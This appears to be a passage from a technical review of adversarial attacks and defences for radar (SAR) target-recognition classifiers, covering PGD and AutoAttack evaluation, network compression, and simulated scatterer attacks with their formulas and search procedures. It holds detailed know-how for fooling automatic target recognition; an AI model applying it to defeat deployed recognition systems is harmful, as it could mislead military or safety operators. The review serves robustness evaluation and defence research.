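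Settling this would take a fairly modest experiment that runs PGD with many steps and restarts on each defended network, then adds other kinds of attack. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) describes the usual tools, AutoAttack and the RobustBench benchmark built on it, and argues for testing at several budgets. Xu and colleagues announced a public release of their code, which should make the experiment easier, but no white-box retest of these networks seems to have appeared. Later work such as *ARMOR* (2026), covered in the next section, directly attacked other adversarially trained MSTAR networks.

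## Networks trained and tested with white-box attacks on MSTAR in 2026

In March 2026, Sachini Wickramasinghe, Tian Ye and colleagues at the University of Southern California published *ARMOR*, which includes a white-box test of the kind the 2021 comparison lacked, though on different networks. They trained three networks on MSTAR with 10-step PGD at a budget of 8/255, then attacked each one with 20-step PGD computed on that network. The networks still classified 75% to 84% of the attacked images correctly. Adversarial training therefore does protect against small pixel changes on MSTAR, and most of the protection remains when the network is shrunk to fit a small onboard chip. The test used only one attack, so worst-case accuracy is probably somewhat lower.

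### Results on vehicles

AlexNet, a general image network from 2012, has roughly 57 million weights. Attn-CNN and Two-Stream, both designed for SAR, each have about half a million or fewer. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with PGD at 8/255.

| Network | Size (MB) | MSTAR, clean | MSTAR, PGD | FUSAR-Ship, clean | FUSAR-Ship, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attn-CNN | 1.96 | 97.57 | 75.71 | 54.52 | 42.36 |
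| AlexNet | 228.12 | 92.29 | 75.42 | 44.96 | 39.04 |
| Two-Stream | 1.01 | 94.76 | 83.79 | 52.05 | 41.81 |

On the 2,425 MSTAR test images, the attack adds 530 errors for Attn-CNN, 409 for AlexNet and 266 for Two-Stream. Attn-CNN has the best clean accuracy but loses the most under attack. It then classifies seven more images correctly than AlexNet, which is too small a difference to rank the two. Two-Stream's 8-point lead under attack is several times the sampling error of about ±1.7 points, but Wickramasinghe and colleagues report one figure per network, and a second training run could give different results.

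In Wickramasinghe and colleagues' MSTAR results, the most robust network is also the smallest. This departs from Mądry and colleagues' finding that adversarial training needs extra capacity, which Wickramasinghe and colleagues give as a reason for compressing robust networks. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report a similar result in *Analyzing the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep SAR Classification Models*, at the much smaller budget of 1/255. Their adversarially trained AConvNet, which has 0.39 million weights, kept 84.08% accuracy under PGD, compared with 71.29% for ResNet101, which has 42.5 million. They attribute the gap to overfitting, which is plausible with 2,747 training images.

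These white-box results are in the same range as the 79.13% that Xu and colleagues measured for plain adversarial training with transferred images. The networks differ, but a white-box attack on Xu and colleagues' network may have given a similar figure.

Wickramasinghe and colleagues give no results for ordinarily trained versions of the three networks, so it is unknown how much adversarial training reduced the networks' clean accuracy.

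### Results on ships

All three networks do much worse on FUSAR-Ship, even before the attack. Wickramasinghe and colleagues trained on 500 images from five classes, or 100 per class if they drew equally from each, compared with about 275 per vehicle type in MSTAR. The FUSAR-Ship test set has 4,006 images, so sampling error is about ±1.5 points and explains almost none of the drop.

The small training set is the most obvious possible cause. When Xu and colleagues cut the MSTAR labels to a tenth, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 34 points instead of 11. The ship task is also harder in itself, because a class such as cargo ships contains many different vessels, while the MSTAR test images show the same ten vehicles as the training images. Results from networks trained normally on the same 500 images would help separate these causes.

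The attack reduces accuracy by about the same proportion on ships as on vehicles. Under attack, Attn-CNN keeps 78% of its clean accuracy on both datasets, AlexNet keeps 87% on ships and 82% on vehicles, and Two-Stream keeps 80% on ships and 88% on vehicles. The low robust accuracy on ships therefore comes mostly from low clean accuracy.

Class imbalance makes even this conclusion uncertain. Wickramasinghe and colleagues list severe imbalance among the difficulties but give no class counts. If one class made up 40% of the test set, a network that always predicted that class would score 40% both on clean images and under any attack. AlexNet, whose accuracy drops only from 44.96% to 39.04%, may partly be doing this. Per-class accuracy would show whether it is.

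### The computing cost of adversarial training

With ten-step PGD, each training step needs eleven pairs of forward and backward passes instead of one, so training takes up to eleven times as much compute. Skipping the weight gradients during the attack roughly halves the compute for those backward passes and brings the multiple closer to eight.

Adversarial training on MSTAR takes little computing time. Over 100 epochs on the 2,747 training images, ordinary training takes 274,700 forward–backward pairs, and training with 10-step PGD takes 3.02 million. Attn-CNN uses 585 million multiply-and-add operations in a forward pass and about twice as many in a full backward pass, so the adversarial run needs about 5.3 × 10¹⁵ multiply-and-add operations. The graphics card used in *ARMOR* has a peak speed of 91.1 trillion operations per second, counting multiplications and additions separately. At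 a tenth of that speed, the run would take about 20 minutes. With a training set as large as ATRNet-STAR, which has about 70 times as many images, it would take about a day at the same image size.

Some methods of adversarial training need less computation. Chen and colleagues started from ordinarily trained networks and fine-tuned them adversarially so that training would converge sooner. Single-step training needs two forward–backward pairs per image instead of eleven, but the network may then resist only the one-step attack, a failure known as catastrophic overfitting. *Avoiding catastrophic overfitting in fast adversarial training with adaptive similarity step size* proposes adjusting the step size to prevent this.

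Training usually happens on the ground, so the computation it requires matters to an aircraft or satellite operator mainly when a network must learn a new target quickly. Model size matters for every image, because onboard computers have little power to spare and weights that don't fit on the chip must come from slower external memory. The space-grade chip that Wickramasinghe and colleagues use as a reference has 38 megabits (about 4.75 megabytes) of on-chip memory. Two-Stream fits easily, while AlexNet is 48 times too large. Classifying an image still takes one forward pass after adversarial training, so onboard computation and memory use increase only if robustness requires a larger network.

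### Pruning and quantization

*ARMOR* mainly aims to compress robust networks for field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits engineers can configure after manufacture. Pruning removes whole channels, each a group of weights that computes one feature across the image, and quantization stores numbers with fewer bits.

1. Train the network with 10-step PGD.
2. For every channel, estimate the hardware cost that its removal would save, g, and its importance, S = |E[(∂L/∂z)·z]|, where z is the channel's output. S approximates how much the loss would change if that output became zero.
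3. Remove the channel with the highest ratio of g to S.
4. Attack the smaller network with 20-step PGD on a small evaluation set, and stop pruning once robust accuracy has fallen by more than 5% of its original value.
5. Save a copy each time the hardware cost has dropped by a set factor, and give the saved copies ten more passes of adversarial training.
6. Convert the weights and activations of the convolutional and fully connected layers from 32-bit numbers to 8-bit integers.

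The importance score in step 2 uses the loss on clean images, so what directly protects robustness is the repeated attack in step 4 and the adversarial fine-tuning in step 5. The results for AlexNet on MSTAR, in per cent, are these:

| AlexNet version | Size (MB) | Clean | PGD, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 228.12 | 92.29 | 75.42 |
| Quantized only | 57.03 | 92.08 | 74.72 |
| Pruned only | 50.00 | 92.49 | 73.94 |
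| Pruned and quantized | 12.50 | 92.41 | 73.11 |

The final network is 18.3 times smaller and correctly classifies 56 fewer attacked images. Attn-CNN shrinks by a factor of 3.6 and loses 1.94 points of robust accuracy, and Two-Stream shrinks by a factor of 5.6 and loses 1.32 points.

AlexNet shrinks so much because it was far too large for the task. Compressed AlexNet is still about 70 times the size of compressed Two-Stream, which takes up 0.18 MB and has 82.47% accuracy under attack. When the network can be chosen freely, starting with Two-Stream would bring a larger gain than compressing AlexNet.

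The 5% limit applies only during pruning, so a finished network can fall below it. One version of Attn-CNN, pruned for speed on a smaller chip, ended at 70.76% under attack, below the limit of 71.92% (5% below the original). Another version pruned for speed reached 77.61%, better than the unpruned network. Because the pruned versions differ by as much as seven points, a loss of two points in a single run is weak evidence that compression reduces robustness.

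Quantization also complicates the attack because rounding makes a network's output change in jumps, so the true gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD can't follow it. An attacker can instead compute gradients on the 32-bit version, or ignore the rounding when computing them on the quantized one. Wickramasinghe and colleagues don't say which they did. If they reused adversarial examples from the 32-bit network, the quantized networks faced an attack transferred from a very similar network. The attack may have been slightly misdirected on FUSAR-Ship, where quantizing the pruned Attn-CNN lowered its clean accuracy from 54.22% to 52.75% but raised its accuracy under PGD from 39.82% to 40.74%.

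### How strong the 20-step attack was

The test attack in *ARMOR* is almost the same as the training attack but runs for 20 steps instead of 10. Both start from the unchanged image, increase the same loss and move each pixel by 2/255 per step. Twenty steps are enough to reach any part of the allowed range, since a pixel needs only eight to cross from one limit to the other. The step size, a quarter of the budget, is also sensible. It most often did best among the three fixed step sizes that Croce and Hein (2020) compared on 43 defended networks in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. Such an attack can still miss harmful changes in three ways.

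The first is a bad starting point for the attack. A restart repeats the attack from another random point within the perturbation budget, and an image counts as an error if any run succeeds. Wickramasinghe and colleagues describe a single run from the unchanged image. Every attack used in training also started there, so the networks were trained most against attacks that follow that path. A large drop in accuracy after ten or twenty restarts would mean that the loss has many separate peaks and a single run often stops at a low one.

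A fixed step can also be too coarse. With steps of 2/255, the change to a pixel can take only nine values between −8/255 and 8/255, unless the pixel hits 0 or 1. Croce and Hein found that the loss levels off after a few steps of the same size, so adding more seldom helps. Their Auto-PGD begins with steps of twice the budget. It halves the step size when fewer than three quarters of the recent steps have raised the loss or when progress has stalled, then resumes from the best point so far. If Auto-PGD found many more errors than PGD on the *ARMOR* networks, the fixed step would be the likely cause.

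The usual loss, cross-entropy, can fail too. It equals −log p_y, where p_y is the probability that the network assigns to the true type. Writing z for the network's raw scores, its gradient with respect to the image is:

(p_y − 1)∇z_y + Σ p_i ∇z_i, summed over the wrong types i

When the network is almost certain, p_y is close to 1 and every other p_i is close to 0, so both terms nearly vanish. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient and can cope with small values, but computer arithmetic may round them to exactly zero, and then the attack stands still. Croce and Hein showed this on a CIFAR-10 network whose gradient was zero for almost every pixel. Dividing all its scores by a constant, which changes none of its answers, made PGD far more effective. They proposed a loss that such scaling can't affect, the difference of logits ratio:

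DLR = −(z_y − the highest wrong score) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest of all the scores. A network that does much worse against attacks using this loss than against attacks using cross-entropy probably has masked gradients.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein combined these remedies into AutoAttack, which leaves the tester no settings to tune. It has four parts:

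- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy.
- Auto-PGD with a version of DLR that aims at one wrong class at a time, for nine wrong classes.
- FAB, which looks for the nearest misclassified image, again for nine wrong classes.
- Square Attack, with 5,000 queries per image.

Croce and Hein tested more than 50 defended networks from 35 papers with AutoAttack, which they present as a minimum test. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers reported in all but two cases, and the reduction exceeded 10% for 13 networks.

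MSTAR suits AutoAttack well because it has ten classes, so the nine classes that AutoAttack targets by default cover every wrong answer. A three-class ship set would need a different targeted loss, since the standard one uses the four highest class scores. Running all four of AutoAttack's attacks on the 2,425 test images would take roughly three times as much computation as the 100-pass training run above, or about an hour on the same card.

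No SAR study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have reported AutoAttack results for an adversarially trained classifier. On CIFAR-10, the RoCL network lost 11 more points of accuracy under AutoAttack than under PGD. The *ARMOR* networks would probably show a smaller difference because, unlike the RoCL network, they did not have ordinary fine-tuning at the end of training.

*Scattering-guided class-irrelevant filtering for adversarially robust SAR automatic target recognition* (2026) describes a network that reconstructs each image using its strongest scattering points. The reported accuracy on MSTAR is above 90% under weak perturbations and above 60% under stronger ones. Because the reconstruction is an added stage, such figures approximate worst-case accuracy only if the attack is adaptive.

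### Several white-box attacks on the same network

Two studies come close to the missing test by running several white-box attacks on adversarially trained SAR networks. Chen and colleagues trained their five networks with 10-step PGD at a budget of 1/255, then tested them at the same budget with 50-step PGD and other attacks, including the fast minimum-norm attack (FMN), which searches for the smallest change that alters the predicted class. They also used OpenSARShip, a set of satellite ship images with three classes and 5,168 training images. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

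| Network | MSTAR, PGD | MSTAR, FMN | OpenSARShip, PGD | OpenSARShip, FMN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AConvNet | 84.08 | 83.54 | 77.67 | 71.63 |
| VGG11 | 82.39 | 81.89 | 70.23 | 62.71 |
| VGG16 | 79.42 | 79.87 | 70.23 | 61.78 |
| ResNet18 | 85.86 | 85.32 | 71.86 | 64.88 |
| ResNet101 | 71.29 | 72.12 | 75.27 | 71.08 |

On MSTAR, no other attack lowered accuracy by more than about half a point beyond PGD. This is encouraging for *ARMOR*, but the comparison used an eighth of its budget, where the loss is closer to linear and different attacks tend to give similar results. On the ship images, FMN left accuracy 4 to 8 points lower than PGD did. Chen and colleagues note that many of these images lie close to a decision boundary, which favors attacks like FMN that search for the nearest boundary. *ARMOR* tested FUSAR-Ship only with PGD, so its accuracies there may be too high by a similar amount.

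Networks trained at 1/255 also lost almost all their resistance to PGD at 3/255. Under an L2 attack of length 0.3, the five MSTAR networks kept only 51% to 62% accuracy. Wickramasinghe and colleagues tested only at 8/255, so how quickly their networks fail at larger budgets is unknown.

Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026) tried nine attacks on an adversarially trained ResNet in *SRAW-Attack*. PGD fooled it on 48.33% of the MSTAR images that it had classified correctly, compared with 79.13% for the undefended network. They don't state how much the attacks could change each pixel, but the image distortion they report for FGSM implies a limit of at least 7/255, and PGD with that limit should fool an undefended network almost every time. Their PGD was therefore probably weak, and the defended network's true accuracy under attack is probably lower than their result implies. The success rates on the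 defended network differ by multiples of about 0.52 percentage points, which suggests that the team attacked only about 190 images, too few to rank the eight attacks that scored between 43.64% and 50.42%.

The ninth attack, designed by Zhang and colleagues, differs from the other eight, with a result of 62.95%. It bends the image instead of adding a pattern to it. The attacker places nine control points on a three-by-three grid and uses gradients to shift them, keeping the central point, where the vehicle is, nearly still and moving the outer eight further. The image stretches smoothly to follow. Training against bounded pixel changes doesn't prepare a network for this attack, because shifting a bright point slightly can change individual pixels by far more than the bound. Zhang and colleagues concede that producing such a warp with real radar echoes would be difficult.

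## Training against simulated radar scatterers

An extra bright reflection is a more plausible change to a radar image than a smooth warp. Peng and colleagues simulated such reflections and used them both to attack classifiers and to train them. With one reflection added to each test image, an AConvNet trained this way classified 80.8% correctly, compared with 39.6% for an ordinarily trained one. But the same training lowered accuracy under PGD from 41.9% to 13.4%. Training on PGD gave almost no protection against added reflections, so an attacker who can make both kinds of change can still defeat either defence.

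### The attributed scattering center model

At high radar frequencies, the echo from a vehicle is close to the sum of the echoes from separate scattering centers, such as corners, edges and curved surfaces. The attributed scattering center model, which dates from the late 1990s, describes each of them with seven numbers. The echo of one scattering center at frequency f and viewing angle φ is:

E(f, φ) = A · (jf/f₀)^α · exp(−j(4πf/c)(x cos φ + y sin φ)) · sinc((2πf/c) · L · sin(φ − φ̄)) · exp(−2πfγ sin φ)

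Here f₀ is the radar's centre frequency, c is the speed of light, j is √−1 and sinc(u) is sin(u)/u.

| Parameter | Meaning | Effect in the image |
|---|---|---|
| A | amplitude, the strength of the echo | brightness |
| x, y | position in range and cross-range | where the bright spot appears |
| L | length, which is 0 for a point-like scatterer | spread over several pixels |
| φ̄ | orientation, the angle from which a long scatterer looks brightest | how strongly it shows over the short arc of the flight path |
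| α | frequency dependence | almost none on MSTAR |
| γ | gradual change of a point-like echo with viewing angle | almost none on MSTAR |

A scatterer's position enters the formula through the phase. An echo from farther away arrives later, and the same delay spans more cycles at a high frequency than at a low one. Moving a scatterer away by one range cell, c/(2B), adds one full turn to the phase difference between the bottom and top of the band. Image formation converts the rate at which phase changes with frequency back into a distance.

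The greater an edge's length L, the narrower the range of angles from which it looks bright. That range is centred on the edge's orientation, φ̄. When L is 0, the sinc term equals 1 and the scatterer is a point.

The exponent α describes how a scatterer's echo varies with frequency, and its value depends on the scatterer's shape. It is 1 for a corner made of flat plates, 0.5 for a cylinder, 0 for a sphere and negative for waves that bend around an edge or a tip. In principle α helps to tell shapes apart, but the MSTAR radar covers only about 9.3 to 9.9 GHz. The ratio f/f₀ therefore stays within 3% of 1, and even α = 1 changes the strength of the echo by no more than 3%. This explains why Peng and colleagues could switch α among its five allowed values without changing the fooling rate. To the classifier, a simulated scatterer is in effect a bright spot or a short streak.

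### From scatterer parameters to pixels

Peng and colleagues turn a set of parameters into a change to an MSTAR image in five steps.

1. Add up the echoes of all the simulated scatterers at 85 frequencies and 85 viewing angles, covering the same ranges as the MSTAR radar.
2. Resample these values from a polar grid of frequency and angle onto a rectangular grid.
3. Multiply by a window that tapers towards the edges of the grid, which weakens the false side peaks around each bright spot.
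4. Pad the grid with zeros to 128 × 128 and apply an inverse Fourier transform.
5. Take the magnitude of each pixel, add it to the measured image and clip the result to the range from 0 to 1.

The result has the blur and side peaks of a real radar response, which a PGD pattern lacks. Adding complex images, in which every pixel has a phase as well as a magnitude, is equivalent to adding radar signals, because the Fourier transform is linear. Peng and colleagues rely on this equivalence, but it doesn't hold for the classifier's images, which contain only magnitudes. Two echoes of magnitude 0.5 in the same pixel can combine to anything between 0 and 1, depending on their phases, while step 5 always gives 1.

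The simulated scatterers can only brighten pixels, whereas a real one could also darken parts of the vehicle by cancelling their echoes. The error is small where the scatterer is much brighter than what lies beneath it. Where the two are similarly bright, the network trains on changes that often differ from what a radar would record.

### The training loop

The attack is called SMGAA, for scattering model guided adversarial attack. Every imaging step is differentiable, so the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels can be carried back to the scatterer parameters:

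∂L/∂θ = Σ (∂L/∂x′ₚ) · (∂x′ₚ/∂θ), summed over all pixels p

Here L is the classifier's loss, θ is one scatterer parameter, and x′ is the altered image. Training on one image then works like this.

1. Draw three scatterers with random shapes, random positions within the vehicle and its radar shadow, and random values for the other parameters.
2. Add them to the image and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to their parameters.
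3. Move each adjustable parameter by a random step in the direction that should raise the loss, within preset limits.
4. Keep the new parameters if the loss did rise. If it didn't, keep them anyway with a probability of one half, so that the search can leave a poor local peak.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 up to 20 times.
6. Train the network on the altered image with its original label.

This is still the min–max problem of adversarial training, but S now contains only the changes that up to three scatterers can produce. No scatterer's response can exceed that of the vehicle's brightest point.

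The search is harder than PGD on the same network, even though it adjusts at most 21 numbers and PGD adjusts 7,744 pixels. The loss rises and falls many times as a scatterer moves across the image, so a gradient search easily stops at a low peak. In a test with a single scatterer, Peng and colleagues found that restricting the starting points to a less sensitive part of the image cut the average fooling rate from 45.6% to 20.9%. Apparently, the gradient search seldom moves a scatterer far from its starting point.

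The test used the same search, but with 100 sets of scatterers in parallel for up to 90 iterations, and kept the most harmful set. That allows up to 9,000 updates per image, compared with 20 in training. The fooling rate also varies greatly with the shape of the scatterer, and the test can select the most harmful shapes from 100 candidates, while the training search is limited to the three drawn for it.

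The network therefore trained mostly on fairly weak examples and was tested on much stronger ones, which makes the measured gain more convincing than if both stages had used the weak search. A longer search during training might give better protection, but twenty gradient computations per image is already twice as many as 10-step PGD uses, and adding candidates multiplies that number.

### Results on AConvNet

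Peng and colleagues trained AConvNet in three ways and tested each version with both kinds of attack. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Training | Clean | One scatterer | Two scatterers | Three scatterers | PGD, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 98.1 | 39.6 | 17.6 | 8.1 | 41.9 |
| On scatterers | 97.4 | 80.8 | 62.5 | 46.3 | 13.4 |
| On PGD | 96.5 | 39.3 | 19.3 | 10.9 | 86.5 |

Each defence works against the attack used in training. Training on scatterers raises accuracy under scatterer attacks by 38 to 45 points and lowers accuracy on clean images by only 0.7 points. The training images always had three scatterers, but the training also protects against attacks with one or two. Training on PGD raises accuracy under PGD by about 45 points.

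Neither gain carries over to the other attack. Out of 1,000 images, the PGD-trained network correctly classifies three fewer than the normal network with one scatterer, 17 more with two and 28 more with three. The largest difference is barely beyond sampling error. Training on scatterers makes the network much easier to fool with PGD, and the 28.5-point drop in accuracy is far too large to be sampling error.

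These appear to be white-box results, with PGD using each network's own gradients. If the team had computed the PGD examples on the normal network and transferred them, the scatterer-trained network's accuracy, 13.4%, would hardly have been so much lower than the normal network's. As with any attack, the accuracies are upper limits on robustness, and the limit is looser for scatterers than for PGD because the scatterer search gets stuck more easily.

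The clean and attacked columns evidently come from different sets of images. The attacks used only the 1,000 images that all eight normally trained networks had classified correctly. The normal AConvNet would score 100% on those images without an attack, so its 98.1% must be its accuracy on the full test set of 2,425. The 1,000 images are also easier than average, at least for normally trained networks, so all three versions would probably score lower under attack on the full set. The defended networks may misclassify some of the 1,000 even without an attack, and the table does not show how many.

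Accuracy also depends on the limit of three scatterers. For the scatterer-trained network, the second scatterer lowers accuracy by 18.3 percentage points and the third by another 16.2, so accuracy was still falling when the test stopped at three. The cap on brightness is also an assumption. Undefended networks fail more often when the cap is higher, and Peng and colleagues did not test the scatterer-trained network above the assumed cap.

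When scatterers fool the defended network, it is somewhat less confident in the wrong target type than the normal network is. With three scatterers, its average confidence is 80.7%, compared with 91.0% for the normal network. That is still too high for an operator to catch most of the errors by rejecting low-confidence answers.

These results come from one small network, AConvNet, and probably from one training run of each version. AConvNet is unusual among the eight networks in its resistance to very faint pixel changes. PGD with a limit of about 1.4/255 fooled it on 5.3% of the images but fooled MobileNetV2 and ShuffleNetV2 on all of them, so training on scatterers could hardly have made PGD more effective against those two. The finding that neither kind of training protects against the other kind of attack probably applies more widely than the finding that training on scatterers makes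 a network weaker against PGD.

### An attacker free to choose either change

Suppose that the attacker may add up to three scatterers or apply PGD at 4/255, and picks whichever works on each image. The defender gets credit for an image only if the network withstands both attacks, so accuracy cannot exceed the lowest figure in that network's row. The limits are:

- 13.4% for the scatterer-trained network, set by PGD.
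- 10.9% for the PGD-trained network, set by three scatterers.
- 8.1% for the normal network, also set by three scatterers.

Gains of roughly 40 points shrink to 5.3 and 2.8 points at best. Random guessing among ten types would score 10%.

Even the order of the three networks is uncertain, because the table doesn't show which images survived which attack. If the two attacks succeeded independently, about 6% of the images (0.463 × 0.134) would survive both attacks on the scatterer-trained network, compared with about 9% for the PGD-trained network and 3% for the normal network. If mostly the same images survive each attack, the true figures are closer to the upper limits. An attacker who applied both changes to the same image could lower all three figures further.

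Mądry and colleagues give evidence that PGD comes close to the worst result any gradient-based attack can achieve, provided the attacks measure the size of a change in the same way and keep it within the same limit. This evidence is the usual basis for treating robustness to PGD as robustness to other attacks, but it does not cover SMGAA. SMGAA is also gradient-based, but it leaves the PGD-trained network with 10.9% accuracy because it searches a different set of changes.

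The scatterer-trained network is also a partial exception to Carlini and colleagues' argument for using pixel budgets as a minimum test. It fails badly under PGD but still classifies four in five images correctly when one scatterer is added. A PGD test alone would therefore have ruled out the only one of the three networks with any real protection against scatterers.

### Why the protection does not carry over

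The sizes of the one-scatterer and PGD changes explain much of the result. Peng and colleagues report the average size of a one-scatterer change in several measures for images of 88 × 88 pixels. These values can be compared with those for PGD at 4/255, assuming it moves every pixel to the limit.

| Measure | One scatterer | PGD, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Average change per pixel | 0.82/255 | 4/255 |
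| L2 length | 2.87 | 1.38 |
| Pixels involved | 50 (with 99% of the energy) | 7,744 |

The scatterer changes the image less in total than PGD does, but concentrates the change in a small area. An L2 norm of 2.87 spread over 50 pixels means a typical change of about 0.4 per pixel, about 25 times the PGD limit of 4/255. Training on PGD at that limit therefore included no examples of such large changes to individual pixels.

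A larger PGD budget would not solve the problem. To cover a change of 0.4, the L∞ budget would have to be at least 0.4, close to the 0.5 at which no classifier can do better than guessing. A classifier can tolerate a scatterer only because it affects so few pixels, and an L∞ budget does not limit how many pixels change.

Conversely, training on scatterers leaves the network vulnerable to PGD. The network learns to handle a few compact, bright additions, but PGD slightly brightens and darkens thousands of pixels. The training does not discourage the network from relying on faint patterns spread across the image.

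Peng and colleagues do not explain why the scatterer-trained network does worse under PGD than the normally trained one. It may have learned to rely less on isolated bright points, which a simulated scatterer can imitate, and more on faint texture, which PGD can easily alter. Measuring how much each network relies on these two features would test this. The obvious remedy is to train on both simulated scatterers and PGD perturbations, which later work tried.

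*Scattering-guided class-irrelevant filtering for adversarially robust SAR automatic target recognition* describes a defence that filters images by their scattering points. Such a filter might remove diffuse noise but leave an added scatterer in place, because the scatterer resembles the features the filter is designed to keep.

### How realistic the simulated scatterers are

An adversarial scatterer is closer than a PGD pattern to something a radar could record, and it survives ordinary image processing better. Peng and colleagues passed attacked images through a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, before giving them to the eight undefended networks. The filter cut PGD's average fooling rate from 53.8% to 7.6%, but cut the rate for three scatterers only from 87.2% to 62.7%. Neither attack took the filter into account, and a PGD attack that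 did would do better than 7.6%. Still, a radar's processing chain is more likely to remove a faint pixel pattern than a bright streak.

Those fooling rates assume that the attacker has access to the classifier. Scatterers computed on one undefended network fooled another only 25.7% of the time on average, even when three were used. An attacker without access to the classifier would therefore succeed much less often, but would still be a threat. Peng and colleagues did not report how well the defended networks resist transferred scatterers.

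The positions of SMGAA's scatterers are less realistic than their responses. SMGAA may put a scatterer in the vehicle's radar shadow, where a real object would return almost nothing because the beam hardly reaches it. Ye, Kannan and colleagues (2023), in *Realistic Scatterer Based Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Classifiers*, add that the shadow moves and changes shape with the direction of the radar. They tested the attack on nine networks and 100 MSTAR images, and discarded every scatterer off the vehicle before scoring the result. With those scatterers removed, SMGAA succeeded much less often than a version designed to keep its scatterers on the vehicle.

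Their version adds a position score to the loss. The score is constant across the vehicle and falls off quickly outside it, so its gradient moves stray scatterers back onto the vehicle. A defender could use the same restriction to avoid training on impossible reflections. Peng and colleagues trained their network partly on scatterers in shadow, so some of its protection may be against changes that no radar would record. Their test has the same flaw, so the network may do better than 46.3% against scatterers that a radar could see.

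### Simulating the vehicle as well as the scatterer

Later studies put the disturbance into a three-dimensional scene instead of adding it to a finished image. *SAR-AE-SFP* (Cui, Duan and colleagues, 2024) calls attacks like SMGAA "pseudo physics" because those attacks start from a single fixed image and do not model how the disturbance changes as the target moves. It changes the reflectivity of small surface patches on a vehicle model and computes the resulting image with RaySAR, a program that traces simulated radar rays. The simulation includes repeated bounces and shadows within the vehicle. The same team's journal article, *SAR-SPA* (Cui, Duan and colleagues, 2025), repeats the criticism and reports success rates that are on average more than 15 points higher than those of image attacks.

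These attacks lower the vehicle's reflectivity towards that of its surroundings, which weakens its echo. SMGAA's simulated scatterers only add brightness, so a network trained on them has not learned to handle missing scatterers. Its accuracy under SMGAA therefore can't be used to estimate its accuracy against these attacks.

The effect depends strongly on the vehicle and the viewing direction. Against a ResNet50, Cui and colleagues reduced accuracy from 100% to 0% for the BRDM2 but caused no errors for the BTR60. For the T72, they optimized one set of surface changes on views 10° apart and tested it at every degree. Averaged over ten networks, the success rate was 84.17% for viewing directions between 0° and 59° but 48.00% between 120° and 179°.

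Luo, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *SAR-PATT*, roughly measure how much less effective an attack becomes when it can only change an object's surface. They changed the simulated echoes freely, looked for surface properties that would reproduce those changes, and then rendered the image again. Averaged over six networks, the fooling rate fell from 99.02% to 97.87% for a car, from 77.14% to 67.02% for a jeep, and by even more for a van. Luo and colleagues attribute the differences to the number and size of the surface patches in each vehicle's model, since one large patch cannot reproduce several different changes.

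What these papers call the "physical" world is also a simulation. RaySAR approximates radar reflection with formulas from optics. Cui and colleagues trained and tested their networks entirely on simulated images, on which the networks were 100% accurate before the attack. Luo and colleagues added three simulated civilian vehicles to MSTAR and attacked only those three. A network could identify these vehicles partly by how rendered images differ from measured ones, so the results may not apply to measured images of tanks and trucks.

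### Changing viewing angles

SMGAA optimizes new scatterers for every image, which assumes that the attacker knows exactly where the radar will be. A real object, however, stays in place when the radar moves. Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2026) dropped the assumption in *SAIPAS* and looked for one fixed arrangement of simulated reflectors that would mislead the classifier from all directions. They calculated how each reflector's echo varies with viewing angle, simulated the radar's image formation and combined the result with measured MSTAR images.

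The attack worked much better when the attacker knew the viewing angle. When the angle was known exactly, one simulated reflector fooled an undefended AConvNet at rates of up to 99.2%. When it was uncertain by 45° either way, the average rate fell to 47.3%. When it was unknown, four reflectors fooled the network 69.1% of the time. These figures can't be compared directly with those of Peng and colleagues, because the reflector models and brightness limits differ. But they suggest that a test like SMGAA, which chooses a new arrangement of reflectors for each view, is harsher than one with a fixed arrangement. Peng and colleagues' defended network might do better than 46.3% against an attacker who had to choose one arrangement in advance.

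Random arrangements with the same angular coverage fooled AConvNet only 7.4% of the time, so adding random bright reflections to the training images would rarely expose the network to a harmful one. A network's success against random reflections is also weak evidence that it can resist deliberately chosen ones.

The simulation by Lemeire and colleagues leaves out echoes that bounce between a reflector and the vehicle, and it ignores cases where the vehicle blocks the radar's view of a reflector. The second omission probably makes the attack look more effective than it is from some directions. The optimization also assumes exact positions and accurate knowledge of the radar. They found no published attack on SAR recognition that anyone had validated with a real radar in flight, so the success rate of a physical attack remains unknown, even against ordinary networks.

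None of the experiments in *SAR-AE-SFP*, *SAR-PATT* and *SAIPAS* included an adversarially trained network. A useful next test would expose the three versions of AConvNet from Peng and colleagues to a fixed set of simulated reflectors over the full range of viewing angles. It would show whether training on scatterers pasted into single images still helps when the echoes change with viewing angle, and whether PGD training helps at all.

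## Training on pixel noise and scatterers together

Training AConvNet on either PGD or added scatterers left it vulnerable to the other attack. In 2024 Wang and colleagues, from the University of Southern California and the US Army Research Laboratory, trained one network on both with a method called FACTUAL. Their ResNet50 classified 99.7% of clean MSTAR images correctly, 89.6% under PGD at 8/255, and 94.4% under PGD and scatterer attacks combined. However, the scatterer attack was probably weak, and their comparison gives wrong figures for two of the four older methods.

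### The on-target scatterer attack

The scatterers in FACTUAL come from the On-Target Scatterer Attack (OTSA), the attack by Ye and colleagues that keeps scatterers on the vehicle. It maximizes the classifier's loss plus a bonus for position:

L(f(x′), y) + (λ/N) · Σ S(xᵢ, yᵢ), summed over the N scatterers

S(x, y) = min( Σ exp(−d²/2σ²), 0.5 ), summed over all pixels of the vehicle

Here d is the distance from the scatterer to a vehicle pixel, λ is 10 and σ is 0.4 pixels. With these values the score S stays at its cap of 0.5 everywhere on the vehicle and drops to about 0.05 one pixel beyond a straight edge. For a single scatterer, moving that one pixel off the vehicle lowers the attack's objective by about 4.5. Reducing the network's confidence in the true type from near certainty to 1% would raise the objective by about as much, so moving a scatterer off the vehicle seldom improves the attack.

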